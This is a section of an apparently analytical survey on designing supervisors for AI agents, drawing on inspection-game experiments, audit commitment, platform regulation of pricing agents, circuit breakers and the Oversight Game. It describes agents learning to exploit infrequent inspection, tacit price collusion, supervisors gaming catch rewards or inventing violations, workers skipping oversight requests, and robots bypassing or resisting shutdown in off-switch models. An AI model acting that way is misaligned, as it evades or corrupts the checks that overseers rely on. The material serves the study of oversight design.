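In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the theory on 196 people in a laboratory. Half were "inspectees", who could steal money from one another, and half were inspectors. Rauhut and Junker describe the design in detail. Participants first earned money in a quiz, so that thieves would be taking something their victims had worked for. In each of 30 periods, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and a catch earned 10, so the theory predicts a theft rate of 50% regardless of the penalty. The penalty was 6 points for half of the periods and 25 for the other half. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one.

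The observed figures below are ranges covering the middle half of the periods. Sessions that began with the low penalty come first.

| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Thefts, observed | 54–66%, 64–72% | 33–46%, 44–52% |
| Inspections, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspections, observed | 48–56%, 54–64% | 31–40%, 42–56% |

The higher penalty reduced inspections, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, contrary to the theory. In *Crime and Punishment*, an earlier presentation of the experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the high penalty lowered the theft rate by 21 percentage points and the inspection rate by 15.

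Rauhut and Junker explain the gap with simulations. The rates of simulated agents that learned from experience and always chose the better option fluctuated around the theoretical rates, and their average theft rate did not respond to the penalty. When random noise made up about half of each decision, the simulated rates resembled those of the human participants. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because people are not fully strategic.

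If they are right, the experiment is weak evidence that penalties will deter AI workers. The participants, students in Leipzig, had 15 periods to adjust to each penalty, and Rauhut found that they learned slowly. Agents that train against each other for millions of steps have far more time to learn to exploit a supervisor that inspects less often. These agents may not reach the equilibrium either, but a principal would be unwise to assume they will make the same mistakes as the students.

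The theory's prediction about inspectors' incentives held up better. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) divided 200 people into citizens and inspectors and varied the inspectors' incentives. Stronger incentives reduced theft, as predicted, but they also increased inspections, which the theory predicts would not change. This error is harmless for a principal, since less theft and more inspection both reduce undetected violations. So increasing the supervisor's reward for catching a violation works whether the agents are strategic or respond mainly to their own incentives, while increasing the worker's penalty works only in the second case.

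These results show only the direction of the effects. Horne and Rauhut (2010) explain in *Using Laboratory Experiments to Study Law and Crime* that a laboratory experiment can test whether a causal mechanism exists but cannot show how much it matters outside the laboratory.

### A model in which the penalty matters again

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) argue that the paradox depends on assuming an infinite population. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with an inspection cost of 1 and a catch reward of 4, as in the robot example. The simulated players imitate each other rather than calculate an equilibrium. At each step, one citizen compares its result with another's and may copy the other's behaviour if the other did better, and one inspector does the same.

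In an infinite population, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium forever. Crime averages 25% whatever the penalty, but higher penalties produce higher peaks. In a finite population, chance eventually wipes out one behaviour in each group, and it never comes back because agents only copy one another. When half of the citizens started as criminals, crime almost always died out if the penalty was very high, and it also died out if the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime. The risk that everyone would become a criminal was greatest at moderate penalties.

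The reasons for this result make it less encouraging for AI oversight. The chance that an agent copies another is the difference between their payoffs, divided by the largest difference that either group can face. If the gain from crime is 20 and the penalty is 200, the largest difference is 180. A punished criminal who compares payoffs with a law-abiding citizen is certain to switch, but inspectors' payoffs never differ by more than 3, so an inspector's chance of switching is at most 3 in 180. High penalties therefore suppress crime by making inspectors slow to stop inspecting when it no longer benefits them. A supervisor that learns from its own reward, on its own scale, would not have this delay. Most learning agents also keep trying alternatives at random, so a behaviour can return after it has disappeared.

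When the penalty is light, inspectors have to inspect so often that by chance all of them can end up doing so, and crime then dies out. This result also depends on a behaviour disappearing permanently, in this case not inspecting.

Ishikawa and Fontanari also studied the case where inspectors are very rare, which in their model makes them adapt much faster than citizens. The penalty again has no effect on the outcome. If crime starts above 25%, all inspectors learn to inspect and crime dies out. If it starts below 25%, inspectors find too little crime to make inspecting worthwhile, so they all stop and crime takes over. A principal who pairs well-behaved workers with a fast-learning supervisor could see a milder version of this second outcome. The supervisor would learn to stop inspecting before the workers had learned to misbehave, and it would look well calibrated at the time.

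### What commitment changes

So far, the supervisor has inspected only as often as it benefits from inspecting. Suppose the company instead fixes the inspection rate at 26%. A shortcut now earns a robot 2 − 0.26 × 8 = −0.08 on average, while complying earns it 0, so raising the rate from 25% to 26% stops every violation.

The supervisor now spends 0.26 per trip on inspections and catches nobody, so it would earn more by stopping. If training could change its policy, the supervisor would start inspecting less often and the robots would return to the square.

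*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a principal that can commit to an audit policy. Agents report their type to receive a payment, as applicants for a benefit do, and the principal announces in advance how likely it is to audit each kind of report. The paper makes the cautious assumption that if the agents have several equilibria, they settle on the one that is worst for the principal.

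In one example, half of the agents are entitled to 1 and half to 2. An agent entitled to 1 gains 1 by claiming 2 and pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie, so the threshold is again the gain divided by the penalty, or 25%. Below the threshold, every agent entitled to 1 lies, and above it, every agent tells the truth. At exactly 25%, agents entitled to 1 do equally well by lying or telling the truth, and the principal may end up with as little as 0.25 per agent. Slightly above 25%, it gets almost 1.875. The principal has no exact optimum, because it always does a little better by moving closer to 25% from above, but at 25% it risks the much lower payoff. In practice, it should stay slightly above the threshold.

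Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves a committed principal worse off. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve its audit rate without changing any agent's incentives. The company could double the robots' penalty to 16 and deter every shortcut by inspecting just over 12.5% of trips. Without commitment, the same penalty increase only raised undetected violations.

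A fixed audit budget can make deterrence impossible. In the two-payment example, a principal that can audit no more than a quarter of the agents cannot rule out an equilibrium in which they all claim 2. For the robots, a supervisor with only enough computing power to check 20% of trips would need a penalty above 10. Das and colleagues also show that a principal that does not know the mix of agents can learn good audit rates over repeated rounds, with its average loss per round shrinking towards zero.

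These results assume that agents know the audit rates and respond to them. An AI worker would have to learn the rate from experience, which could take many violations if audits are rare. The principal also has to ensure that the supervisor keeps to the committed rate. It could freeze the supervisor's policy before the workers start training, or write the inspection rate into the software and let the supervisor judge only what it finds. A frozen supervisor, like a fixed filter, can't respond to new kinds of violation. Fixing only the rate partly avoids this problem. If the worker and supervisor keep learning together, like the worker and auditor that Agarwal and colleagues trained, the supervisor's own reward again determines how often it inspects.

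### Paying for catches or for harm avoided

The company can reward the supervisor for catches, as above, or reduce its reward when harm occurs. Which is better depends on whether inspections happen early enough to prevent the harm, and on whether the supervisor considers how the workers will respond when it chooses its inspection rate.

Suppose an inspection can still prevent the harm, for example because the supervisor checks a robot's planned route. The supervisor loses 4 for each violation it misses. If robots plan shortcuts on a share x of trips, inspecting a trip lowers its payoff by 1 but avoids an expected loss of 4x. It therefore does equally well by inspecting or not when x is 25%, as with a catch reward of 4. If the supervisor can only check logs afterwards, it loses 4 for every violation whether or not it inspects. Inspecting then avoids no loss on the current trip, so the supervisor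 never inspects, and the robots always take the shortcut.

A supervisor can also commit to an inspection rate, knowing that the robots will adapt to it. At 24%, a shortcut is still slightly profitable and every robot takes it, while at 26% none does. A supervisor rewarded 4 per catch gains 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 per trip at the lower rate and loses 0.26 at the higher one, so it chooses 24% and lets the violations continue. A supervisor that loses 4 for each missed violation loses 3.28 per trip at 24% and only 0.26 at 26%, so it chooses 26% and deters all violations.

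| Supervisor's reward | Violations without commitment | Violations if the supervisor commits to its own best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 4 per catch | 25% | 100% |
| Loses 4 per missed violation, and inspections prevent harm | 25% | 0% |
| Loses 4 per violation, and inspections come too late | 100% | 0% |

A supervisor can end up in the right-hand column without planning ahead. If it learns slowly and the workers adapt quickly, its training will mostly reflect how each inspection rate performs once the workers have adjusted to it. A catch reward would then tend to push the rate to just below the level that deters. The company can avoid this by setting the rate itself. If it can't set the rate, a loss for harm is safer, provided the supervisor's training covers a long enough period for deterrence to affect its reward.

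The United States once commonly paid individual law enforcers for catches too, but had largely stopped by the late nineteenth century because of concerns that the payments distorted their efforts (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2023). *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* (2021) shows one such distortion in a model of an officer who divides time between patrolling and investigating. As the officer's incentives become stronger, crime first falls and then rises. The model also includes wrongful arrests, which the basic inspection game leaves out. An officer who is paid for arrests and faces little penalty for mistakes investigates carelessly, which weakens deterrence because obeying the law no longer protects people from punishment. In the model, raising a very low penalty for wrongful arrest can therefore reduce both crime and false convictions, while raising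 it further protects the innocent but increases crime. An AI supervisor with a catch reward of 1,000 would have a strong incentive to report violations that never happened, so the principal would need some way to verify its reports.

The main obstacle to paying for harm avoided is that it is hard to measure. A company can count catches, but it may never hear about the violations that its supervisor missed, so the count alone is weak evidence of safety. In the original game, robots take the shortcut on 25% of trips and the supervisor inspects 25% of trips, so it catches a robot on 6.25% of them. It would catch just as many if every robot took the shortcut on every trip and it inspected only 6.25% of trips. The authority in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* faces this problem because it sees neither how hard its agent monitors nor how much misbehaviour there is. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) found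 that if the agent already cares strongly about curbing misbehaviour, a higher payment per detection leads it to monitor less, and misbehaviour rises.

This can happen in the robot example if the supervisor that loses 4 for each missed violation and chooses its own inspection rate also earns a reward for each catch. Up to a reward of about 12, it still prefers to deter every shortcut. Above that, the rewards for catches outweigh the losses from missed shortcuts, so it lowers its inspection rate to just under 25% so that there are shortcuts to catch.

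## Supervisors that set the rules for a group of agents

Supervisors that override or inspect workers look for a worker that is doing something wrong. In some groups, every worker behaves as its owner wants and the harm comes from the workers' combined actions, so checking each worker separately finds nothing to stop or penalise. A supervisor can still reduce the harm by changing the rules for the whole group.

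### Harm without a misbehaving agent

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which several people, the principals, each delegate to their own AI agent. It distinguishes control failures, in which an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, from cooperation failures, in which the agents work badly together even if each serves its principal perfectly. Both kinds of failure can come from poor alignment (differing preferences) or poor capabilities.

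In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beachfront road. Suppose each journey is worth the same to the passenger as to the car.

| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
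| First car takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and their passengers get 3 each. If one car took the beachfront, the passengers would average 4. Sourbut and colleagues call this shortfall welfare regret, and show that it can be arbitrarily large in a game's only equilibrium even when every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its principal. A supervisor that compared each car's choice with its own passenger's wishes would find no fault with either car.

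A motorway toll of 1.5 would remove the congestion. Sharing the motorway would then yield 1.5 per car, less than the 2 on the beachfront, so one car would move there. The total would rise from 6 to 8, counting the toll money. No rule about routes can produce a higher total. Each passenger would most like to have the motorway alone, which would give an average of 6, but they cannot both have it.

Sourbut and colleagues measure welfare across the principals only, which leaves out harm to outsiders. For example, two sellers' agents that keep prices high together are cooperating well by this measure, because the shoppers have no agent in the game. The shoppers' losses, like those of the pedestrians in the delivery example, count only if the supervisor's reward includes them.

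### How pricing agents collude

*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, by Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), models an online marketplace with two sellers, where the platform acts as supervisor by deciding which sellers shoppers can see. Each seller pays 1 to produce a unit and chooses among five prices from 0.95 to 2.1. Shoppers can buy either product or neither.

Let D be 1 plus the sum of exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) over the sellers on display, where pⱼ is seller j's price. Seller i's share of the shoppers is exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25)/D. Consumer surplus, the benefit that shoppers get from the available products after paying for them, is 0.25 × ln(D). When the platform displays both sellers and they charge the same price, these formulas give:

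| Price | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2375 | 0.116 | 0.942 |
| 1.525 | 0.244 | 0.666 |
| 1.8125 | 0.329 | 0.414 |
| 2.1 | 0.315 | 0.213 |

The sellers earn the most in total when both charge 1.8125. If they set prices only once, both would end up at 1.525, because a seller that cut its price to 1.525 while its rival stayed at 1.8125 would earn 0.358 and leave the rival with 0.175. But the sellers set prices repeatedly, and each sees the other's last price. If the rival responds to a cut by cutting too, the first seller gains about 0.03 once and then loses about 0.08 in every later round. High prices can therefore persist without any agreement or communication between the sellers.

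Brero and colleagues build on earlier simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which common learning algorithms learned collusive pricing from profit feedback alone. Antitrust law probably doesn't cover this, since there is no explicit agreement. A supervisor assigned to one seller would see that seller's agent doing its job of raising the seller's profit.

### The supervisor as leader

A Stackelberg game is a game in which a leader commits to a policy and the followers then respond to it. Here the supervisor leads and the workers follow. The supervisor looks for the rule π that maximises the expected value of

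V(π, w(π)),

where V is the supervisor's reward and w(π) is how the workers behave once they have adapted to the rule. A committed inspection rate is one example of such a rule. The difficulty is that w changes whenever π does, so the supervisor cannot judge a new rule by how the workers behaved under the old one.

Brero and colleagues gave their platform a reward equal to consumer surplus and a family of threshold rules to choose from. A threshold rule sets a price ceiling, which may depend on the prices the sellers have just posted, and displays every seller at or below it. With a ceiling of 1.2375, a seller that charges more sells nothing and a seller that charges 0.95 loses money on each sale, so both charge 1.2375. They prove that if sellers can choose any price, a ceiling just above their cost can bring consumer surplus arbitrarily close to its maximum.

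The platform has to find such a rule by trial and error. Each training episode runs as follows:

1. The platform fixes a display rule.
2. The sellers adapt to it for 50,000 rounds by Q-learning. The platform receives no reward.
3. The sellers stop learning and trade for another 30 rounds, and the platform receives the consumer surplus from each.
4. Training updates the platform's policy, and the sellers start exploring again.

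Training lasted 50 million steps, or about 1,000 episodes. Across ten runs, the learned rules brought consumer surplus close to its maximum of just over 0.94. By the end, the platform displayed both sellers, and both charged the lowest profitable price.

The order of events matters a great deal. When the platform received its reward in every round, while the sellers were still learning, it did no better than the best hand-written rule. Training also failed when the platform's choices varied at random within an episode, because the sellers could not learn how to respond. The hand-written rules, by Justin Johnson and colleagues, raised consumer surplus but displayed only one seller at a time. At a price of 1.2375, offering one product instead of two lowers consumer surplus from 0.942 to 0.774.

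A principal may not be able to observe everything this training used, so Brero and colleagues repeated it without the sellers' internal learning data, and it worked about as well. It also worked with a cruder reward that rose with the number of sellers displayed and fell with their prices. A platform can calculate this reward without knowing how much shoppers value each product.

The rules were less reliable when the market changed. If each unit costs 1.38 to produce, a ceiling of 1.2375 leaves sellers with no profitable price. In tests with higher costs, rules with a single fixed ceiling left shoppers with zero surplus. Rules whose ceiling depended on the posted prices became much more robust when the sellers charged random prices in 40% of the scored rounds during training. This change did not improve fixed ceilings, because no single ceiling suits both low and high production costs.

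### When the platform cannot see the sellers' costs

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) made this uncertainty part of the problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The sellers' cost is either 1.0 or 1.5, with equal probability. Both sellers know which, but the platform sees only their prices and must commit to one rule for both cases. The sellers now choose among 15 prices from 1.0 to 2.1.

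A low fixed price cap of about 1.08 would give a consumer surplus of about 1.10 if sellers' costs were low and zero if they were high, for an average of 0.55. The best fixed cap is 1.55, just above the high cost, but sellers then charge 1.55 even when their costs are low.

The strongest hand-designed rule in the study sets the ceiling at the lower of the two posted prices, but never below 1.3143 or above 1.55. When the lower price is within that range, only the cheaper seller appears, which rewards undercutting. When both prices are below 1.3143, both sellers appear, so neither gains from a further price war. The learned rules come from 25 separate training runs.

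| Display rule | Surplus at cost 1.0 | Surplus at cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Lower posted price, within limits | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| Learned rules, mean | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

On average, the learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4% but did worse than the hand-designed rule. Five of the 25 runs scored below 0.58, and six reached the highest score, 0.755. A principal would therefore need to train several supervisors and test them on new sellers before choosing one. The rule that scored best on the validation sellers was one of the six that reached 0.755, and it beat the hand-designed rule by about 0.02, which is a small gain for 25 training runs.

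When the best learned rule and the hand-designed one succeed, they lead to the same prices, 1.3143 when sellers' costs are low and 1.55 when they are high. But with low costs, sellers reached 1.3143 in all 25 tests of the learned rule and in only 20 of 25 tests of the hand-designed one. The two rules treat equal prices identically and differ only when one seller charges less, which changes the profits sellers earn while they explore. A supervisor can thus improve results by shaping how workers learn, even if the equilibrium stays the same. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this only with Q-learning sellers and leave open whether the advantage would persist with other kinds of sellers.

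Their method also depends on the platform following the same rule while sellers adapt as it does later, while the platform collects its reward. If its policy could differ between these phases, the platform could lead sellers into one kind of behaviour and then switch to a rule that exploits that behaviour. Gerstgrasser and colleagues produced this failure in an experiment, and they prevent it by allowing the policy to depend only on what happens in the market. Someone would have to impose this restriction on a real platform.

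### A platform that earns its own revenue

In both platform studies, the supervisor is rewarded for how much shoppers benefit. A commercial marketplace also has to consider its own income, and the market in the first study shows how that could change the rule.

Suppose the platform takes 10% of sales. By the demand formula, it earns 0.121 per round when both sellers charge 1.2375, 0.142 when they charge 1.525, and 0.147 when they charge 1.8125. It therefore prefers 1.8125, the price at which the sellers profit most from colluding. It could secure that price by hiding any seller that charges less, perhaps claiming that low prices signal poor quality. Consumer surplus would then be 0.414, compared with 0.942 under the rule that protects shoppers. The supervisor would have the same powers and training method as before, but a different reward.

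The platform's preferred prices also depend on how it is paid. With a fixed fee per sale, it would want as many sales as possible and so would favour low prices, since about 98% of shoppers buy at a price of 1.2375 and 81% at 1.8125. A principal that cannot remove a supervisor's financial interest may still be able to choose one that roughly matches the principal's own goals.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues did train self-interested leaders in a modified version of the arcade game *Space Invaders*, in which one player can sell ammunition to another. Whichever player had the power to commit, buyer or seller, shifted prices and payoffs in its own favour. Commitment helps a supervisor increase whatever its reward measures, even if that is its own income.

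A supervisor designed to improve outcomes can also make them worse. Brero and colleagues mention an earlier study of electricity markets in which Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin trained a regulator agent to reduce collusion, without the leader–follower structure. The regulator's intervention left welfare lower than collusion had.

### Supervisors that pay workers

A supervisor can change workers' rewards instead of restricting their actions. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that learn to give one another rewards. These agents are fellow workers, but a supervisor could use the same method.

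Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which gives every other agent extra reward based on what that agent has just done. The recipients add this to their own rewards and update their policies. The agent that gave the reward then observes how they behave in a new episode and adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward minus a penalty for the amount it gave.

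One test was a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, which opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 point by moving to the lever, so neither has a reason to pull it unless the other gives it slightly more than 1 point in return. Agents that used these transfers came close to the best possible total of 9, while agents without them ended with a negative total.

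Yang and colleagues also tried treating payment as another action in ordinary reinforcement learning, which worked in some runs and failed in others. A payment affects the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually in a later episode, so the payer gets no immediate sign of whether it helped. Brero and colleagues' platform had the same problem when it received its reward before the sellers had adapted.

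In Cleanup, a harder game, agents collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. One agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as agents trained by a single controller to maximise the joint reward.

An agent that can reward others can also use that ability to benefit itself at the group's expense. When Yang and colleagues paired such an agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary agent learned to cooperate and the rewarding agent learned to defect. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperate. In the usual version of this game, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A transfer of just over 1 from the defector therefore makes cooperating slightly better than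 defecting for the other agent. The cooperator ends up with about −2, about what it would get if both defected, while the defector keeps nearly all of the gain over mutual defection.

Yang and colleagues warn that how to stop agents from misusing payments to exploit others is still an open question. Their agents cannot refuse a payment, so a large enough one can outweigh the rest of an agent's reward. If a principal lets a supervisor pay workers, the limit on payments matters as much as the supervisor's own reward. If payments were unlimited and cost the supervisor nothing, it could in effect replace the workers' rewards with its own.

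### Changing the size of the group

If a group is hard to monitor, a principal can also make it smaller. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) analyses this choice in a purely theoretical model. The principal sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output, and the noise grows with the number of workers. A supervisor can reduce the noise by spending resources on monitoring. The principal chooses the team's size and the bonuses the workers and supervisor receive per unit of measured output.

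Suppose each unit of output is worth 10 and the variance of the noise grows with the square of the team's size. The best bonus for each worker is then 5, whatever monitoring costs. If the best team has 16 workers and monitoring becomes four times as expensive, the best team shrinks to 4. The supervisor's bonus falls from about 14.1 to 7.1, even though monitoring is harder, because a smaller team needs less of it.

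The workers' bonus stays constant only if the noise is a power function of team size. With other forms, it changes, but by less than if team size were fixed. The model assumes identical workers that dislike variable rewards, and its principal maximises profit, not safety. Ray's supervisor earns more when the team's measured output rises, so it shares the workers' interest in output and isn't independent in the sense used here. The model supports using fewer agents when oversight becomes more expensive, but it doesn't show how many agents are safe.

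### Monitoring the group and stopping it

Display rules and payments need a supervisor that can predict how workers will respond, so a principal also needs protection against group behaviour that nobody predicted. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that tests of single agents miss behaviour that appears only when agents interact over many rounds, and that agents can act faster than human reviewers can follow. Their framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends controls that include checking the system's final output against the user's original task, screening for anomalies in what agents pass to one another, and saving checkpoints so that operators can return the system to an earlier state.

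For the fastest failures, the supervisor needs an automatic circuit breaker that pauses the whole group when some combined measure crosses a limit. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too far.

Suppose 1,000 agents each send an outside server an average of 2 requests a minute, independently and at random, and the server fails at 5,000 requests a minute. If something prompts every agent to send 6 requests in the same minute, the server fails, although 6 requests from one agent would be unremarkable. The principal could prevent this by limiting each agent to 4 requests a minute, which keeps the total at or below 4,000. But in a normal minute, the limit would needlessly restrict about 53 agents that would otherwise send more than 4. A circuit breaker that counts all requests together and trips at 4,000 allows the same maximum, and would almost never trip in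 normal use because the total is usually within about 100 of 2,000.

This calculation relies on the agents acting independently in normal times. If they often react to the same news or share the same underlying model, harmless surges will be common, and the principal will have to accept either more false alarms or a higher limit. A breaker also stops agents that have done nothing wrong, and it detects only what it measures. Agents that learn from being paused may keep their activity just below the limit or spread their requests across several servers.

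Whether anyone can install a breaker depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. When one organisation governs every agent, it can pause them all. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each can stop only its own agents, so the agreement has to include a breaker for the whole group. If that environment is a marketplace, the platform is well placed to operate the breaker, but if it earns commission, it loses income whenever trading stops. On the open internet, no authority governs all the agents, and an organisation may be able to do little more than disconnect its own.

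## Oversight that works only when the agent asks for it

A supervisor can rarely check every action, so a principal may let workers request oversight when a decision looks risky. The supervisor then depends on those requests, and a worker that loses reward when someone corrects it has a reason not to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (2025; ICML 2026), William Overman and Mohsen Bayati look for rewards under which a worker that gains by no longer asking for oversight cannot make its overseer worse off.

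### The off-switch game

Their model extends a simpler one from *The Off-Switch Game*, in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for the person to either permit the action or switch the robot off.

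Suppose the robot believes that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide and the person always chooses correctly, only a good plan goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the person's decision reflects something the robot doesn't know. A robot that already knew the person's wishes would gain nothing by waiting.

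People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by bypassing anyone who is wrong more than 40% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that this choice depends on only five statistics. In a later variant by Andrew Garber and colleagues, which Overman and Bayati cite, private information can lead even a robot that shares the person's goals to resist shutdown.

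### How the Oversight Game works

The worker in the Oversight Game already has a policy for its task, and nobody retrains it. An added policy, which works like a gate, chooses at every step between "play" (act without permission) and "ask". At the same moment, the supervisor chooses between "trust" and "oversee". Their choices determine what happens:

| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor oversees |
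|---|---|---|
| Worker plays | The worker's action runs | The worker's action runs |
| Worker asks | The worker's action runs | The supervisor approves the action, replaces it or shuts the system down |

The agent and the supervisor choose at the same time, so a request cannot alert a supervisor that isn't already paying attention. The agent has to learn to ask in the same states where the supervisor learns to oversee. Overman and Bayati describe the supervisor as a human, but the mathematics doesn't require one, and their experiments use a trained policy instead.

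Each agent has its own reward, which can depend on the state and on both choices. In one version, the rewards per step are, apart from a small charge for each step taken:

- Worker: −λ if an unsafe action runs, and −c_ask if it asks
- Supervisor: −λ if an unsafe action runs, and −c_over if it oversees

The off-switch game is the special case with a single decision, in which the supervisor always oversees and can only approve the action or shut the system down. But the robot in that game defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants, while the worker here learns from its reward when asking is worthwhile.

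### Markov potential games

The main guarantee applies when the Oversight Game is a Markov potential game. This is a Markov game in which a single function, the potential, tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy. Let w be the worker's policy and v the supervisor's, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total discounted rewards that the worker and the supervisor expect. The game has a potential Φ if, from every starting state and for all policies,

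V₁(w′, v) − V₁(w, v) = Φ(w′, v) − Φ(w, v)

V₂(w, v′) − V₂(w, v) = Φ(w, v′) − Φ(w, v).

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) introduced this definition and proved that agents in such a game get within any chosen error of an equilibrium if each improves its own policy by gradient steps, without coordinating with the others. Independent learning has no such guarantee in most Markov games.

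The potential tracks what the supervisor gains from its own changes, but the worker's changes can affect the supervisor in other ways. The supervisor's value therefore has two parts,

V₂(w, v) = Φ(w, v) + U₂(w),

where U₂ depends only on the worker's policy. Theorem 1 of *The Oversight Game* adds the ask-burden condition, which requires that U₂ doesn't fall when the worker switches from ask to play in some state. In other words, the supervisor must not benefit from requests as such, apart from what they achieve.

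The theorem states that if the game has a potential and the ask-burden condition holds, a switch from ask to play that doesn't lower the worker's value cannot lower the supervisor's. The proof is short:

1. The worker switches from ask to play in one state, and V₁ rises or stays the same.
2. Only the worker's policy has changed, so Φ changes by exactly as much as V₁ and doesn't fall.
3. By the ask-burden condition, U₂ doesn't fall either.
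4. V₂ is the sum of Φ and U₂, so it doesn't fall.

The same argument applies when the worker stops asking in one state after another. If the worker gains each time and the supervisor's policy stays the same, the supervisor's value never drops at any step.

### Two versions of a crossing

Suppose a delivery robot is about to drive fast over a crowded crossing. An override would prevent an expected harm of 10, and the company subtracts that harm from both the robot's and the supervisor's rewards. The robot loses 1 by asking, because of the delay, and the supervisor loses 2 by handling a request. Overseeing reduces the supervisor's reward by another 2, whether or not the robot has asked. The table shows all rewards relative to the case where the robot plays and the supervisor trusts. In the last two columns, the company no longer subtracts harm from the robot's reward, so an override only delays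 the robot and reduces its reward by 5.

| Choices | Robot, harm charged to both | Supervisor, harm charged to both | Φ | Robot, not charged for harm | Supervisor, robot not charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, trust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Play, oversee | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ask, trust | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Ask, oversee | 9 | 6 | 7 | −6 | 6 |

When both agents bear the harm, Φ changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. For example, if the supervisor oversees, the robot gains 9 by asking and Φ also rises by 9. The ask-burden condition holds because a request burdens the supervisor more than the robot. If the supervisor oversees only 5% of the time, asking is worth −1 + 0.05 × 10 = −0.5 to the robot, so it gains 0.5 by switching to play. This switch raises the supervisor's average reward from −1.6 to −0.1, as the theorem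 predicts.

But the robot now drives fast over a crowded crossing. The theorem compares playing to asking a supervisor that rarely responds. Since asking such a supervisor does little good, the comparison doesn't show that the outcome is safe.

If handling a request did not reduce the supervisor's reward, the game would still have a potential, but the ask-burden condition would fail. With the supervisor again overseeing 5% of the time, the robot would still gain 0.5 by switching to play, but its switch would lower the supervisor's average reward from 0.4 to −0.1.

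When the robot isn't charged for harm, the game has no potential. Suppose the agents start with play and trust and change one choice at a time. The robot loses 1 by asking, the supervisor gains 8 by overseeing, the robot gains 6 by returning to play, and the supervisor gains 2 by returning to trust. These changes add up to 15, but the agents are back where they started, so the changes in any function of their choices must add up to 0. No function can therefore match all four changes. In the first game, the same sequence gives −1 + 8 − 9 + 2 = 0.

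The guarantee also fails. If the robot asks and the supervisor oversees, the robot gains 6 by switching to play, and the supervisor's payoff drops from 6 to −2. Playing is better for the robot regardless of what the supervisor does, so the supervisor ends up trusting it and nobody prevents the harm.

In a one-state game of this form, a potential exists only if an override is worth the same to both agents. This condition is demanding for an independent supervisor, since an override usually delays the worker and helps the supervisor. Overman and Bayati also describe a version without identical rewards, in which the supervisor's only power is to shut the system down. For this version, they assume that the potential exists and that the worker's action is worth at least as much to the human as to the worker. The second assumption rules out a worker that gains by harming the human, which is the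 case that matters most for safety.

### The safe policy with the least oversight

The simplest way to create a potential is to give the worker's gate and the supervisor the same reward. At each step, both lose λ if an unsafe action runs, c_ask if the worker asks, and c_over if the supervisor oversees. The expected total of this shared reward is then the potential, U₂ is zero, and the ask-burden condition holds automatically. The principal has to specify which actions are unsafe and the penalty for oversight, but doesn't need to know the reward originally used to train the worker.

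Theorem 2 concerns the joint policy with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing among those that never let an unsafe action run. Under this joint policy, neither agent can increase the shared reward by changing only its own policy in a way that keeps the system safe. The theorem applies only if at least one safe joint policy exists, so the supervisor needs some safe response to a dangerous action, even if that is only shutdown.

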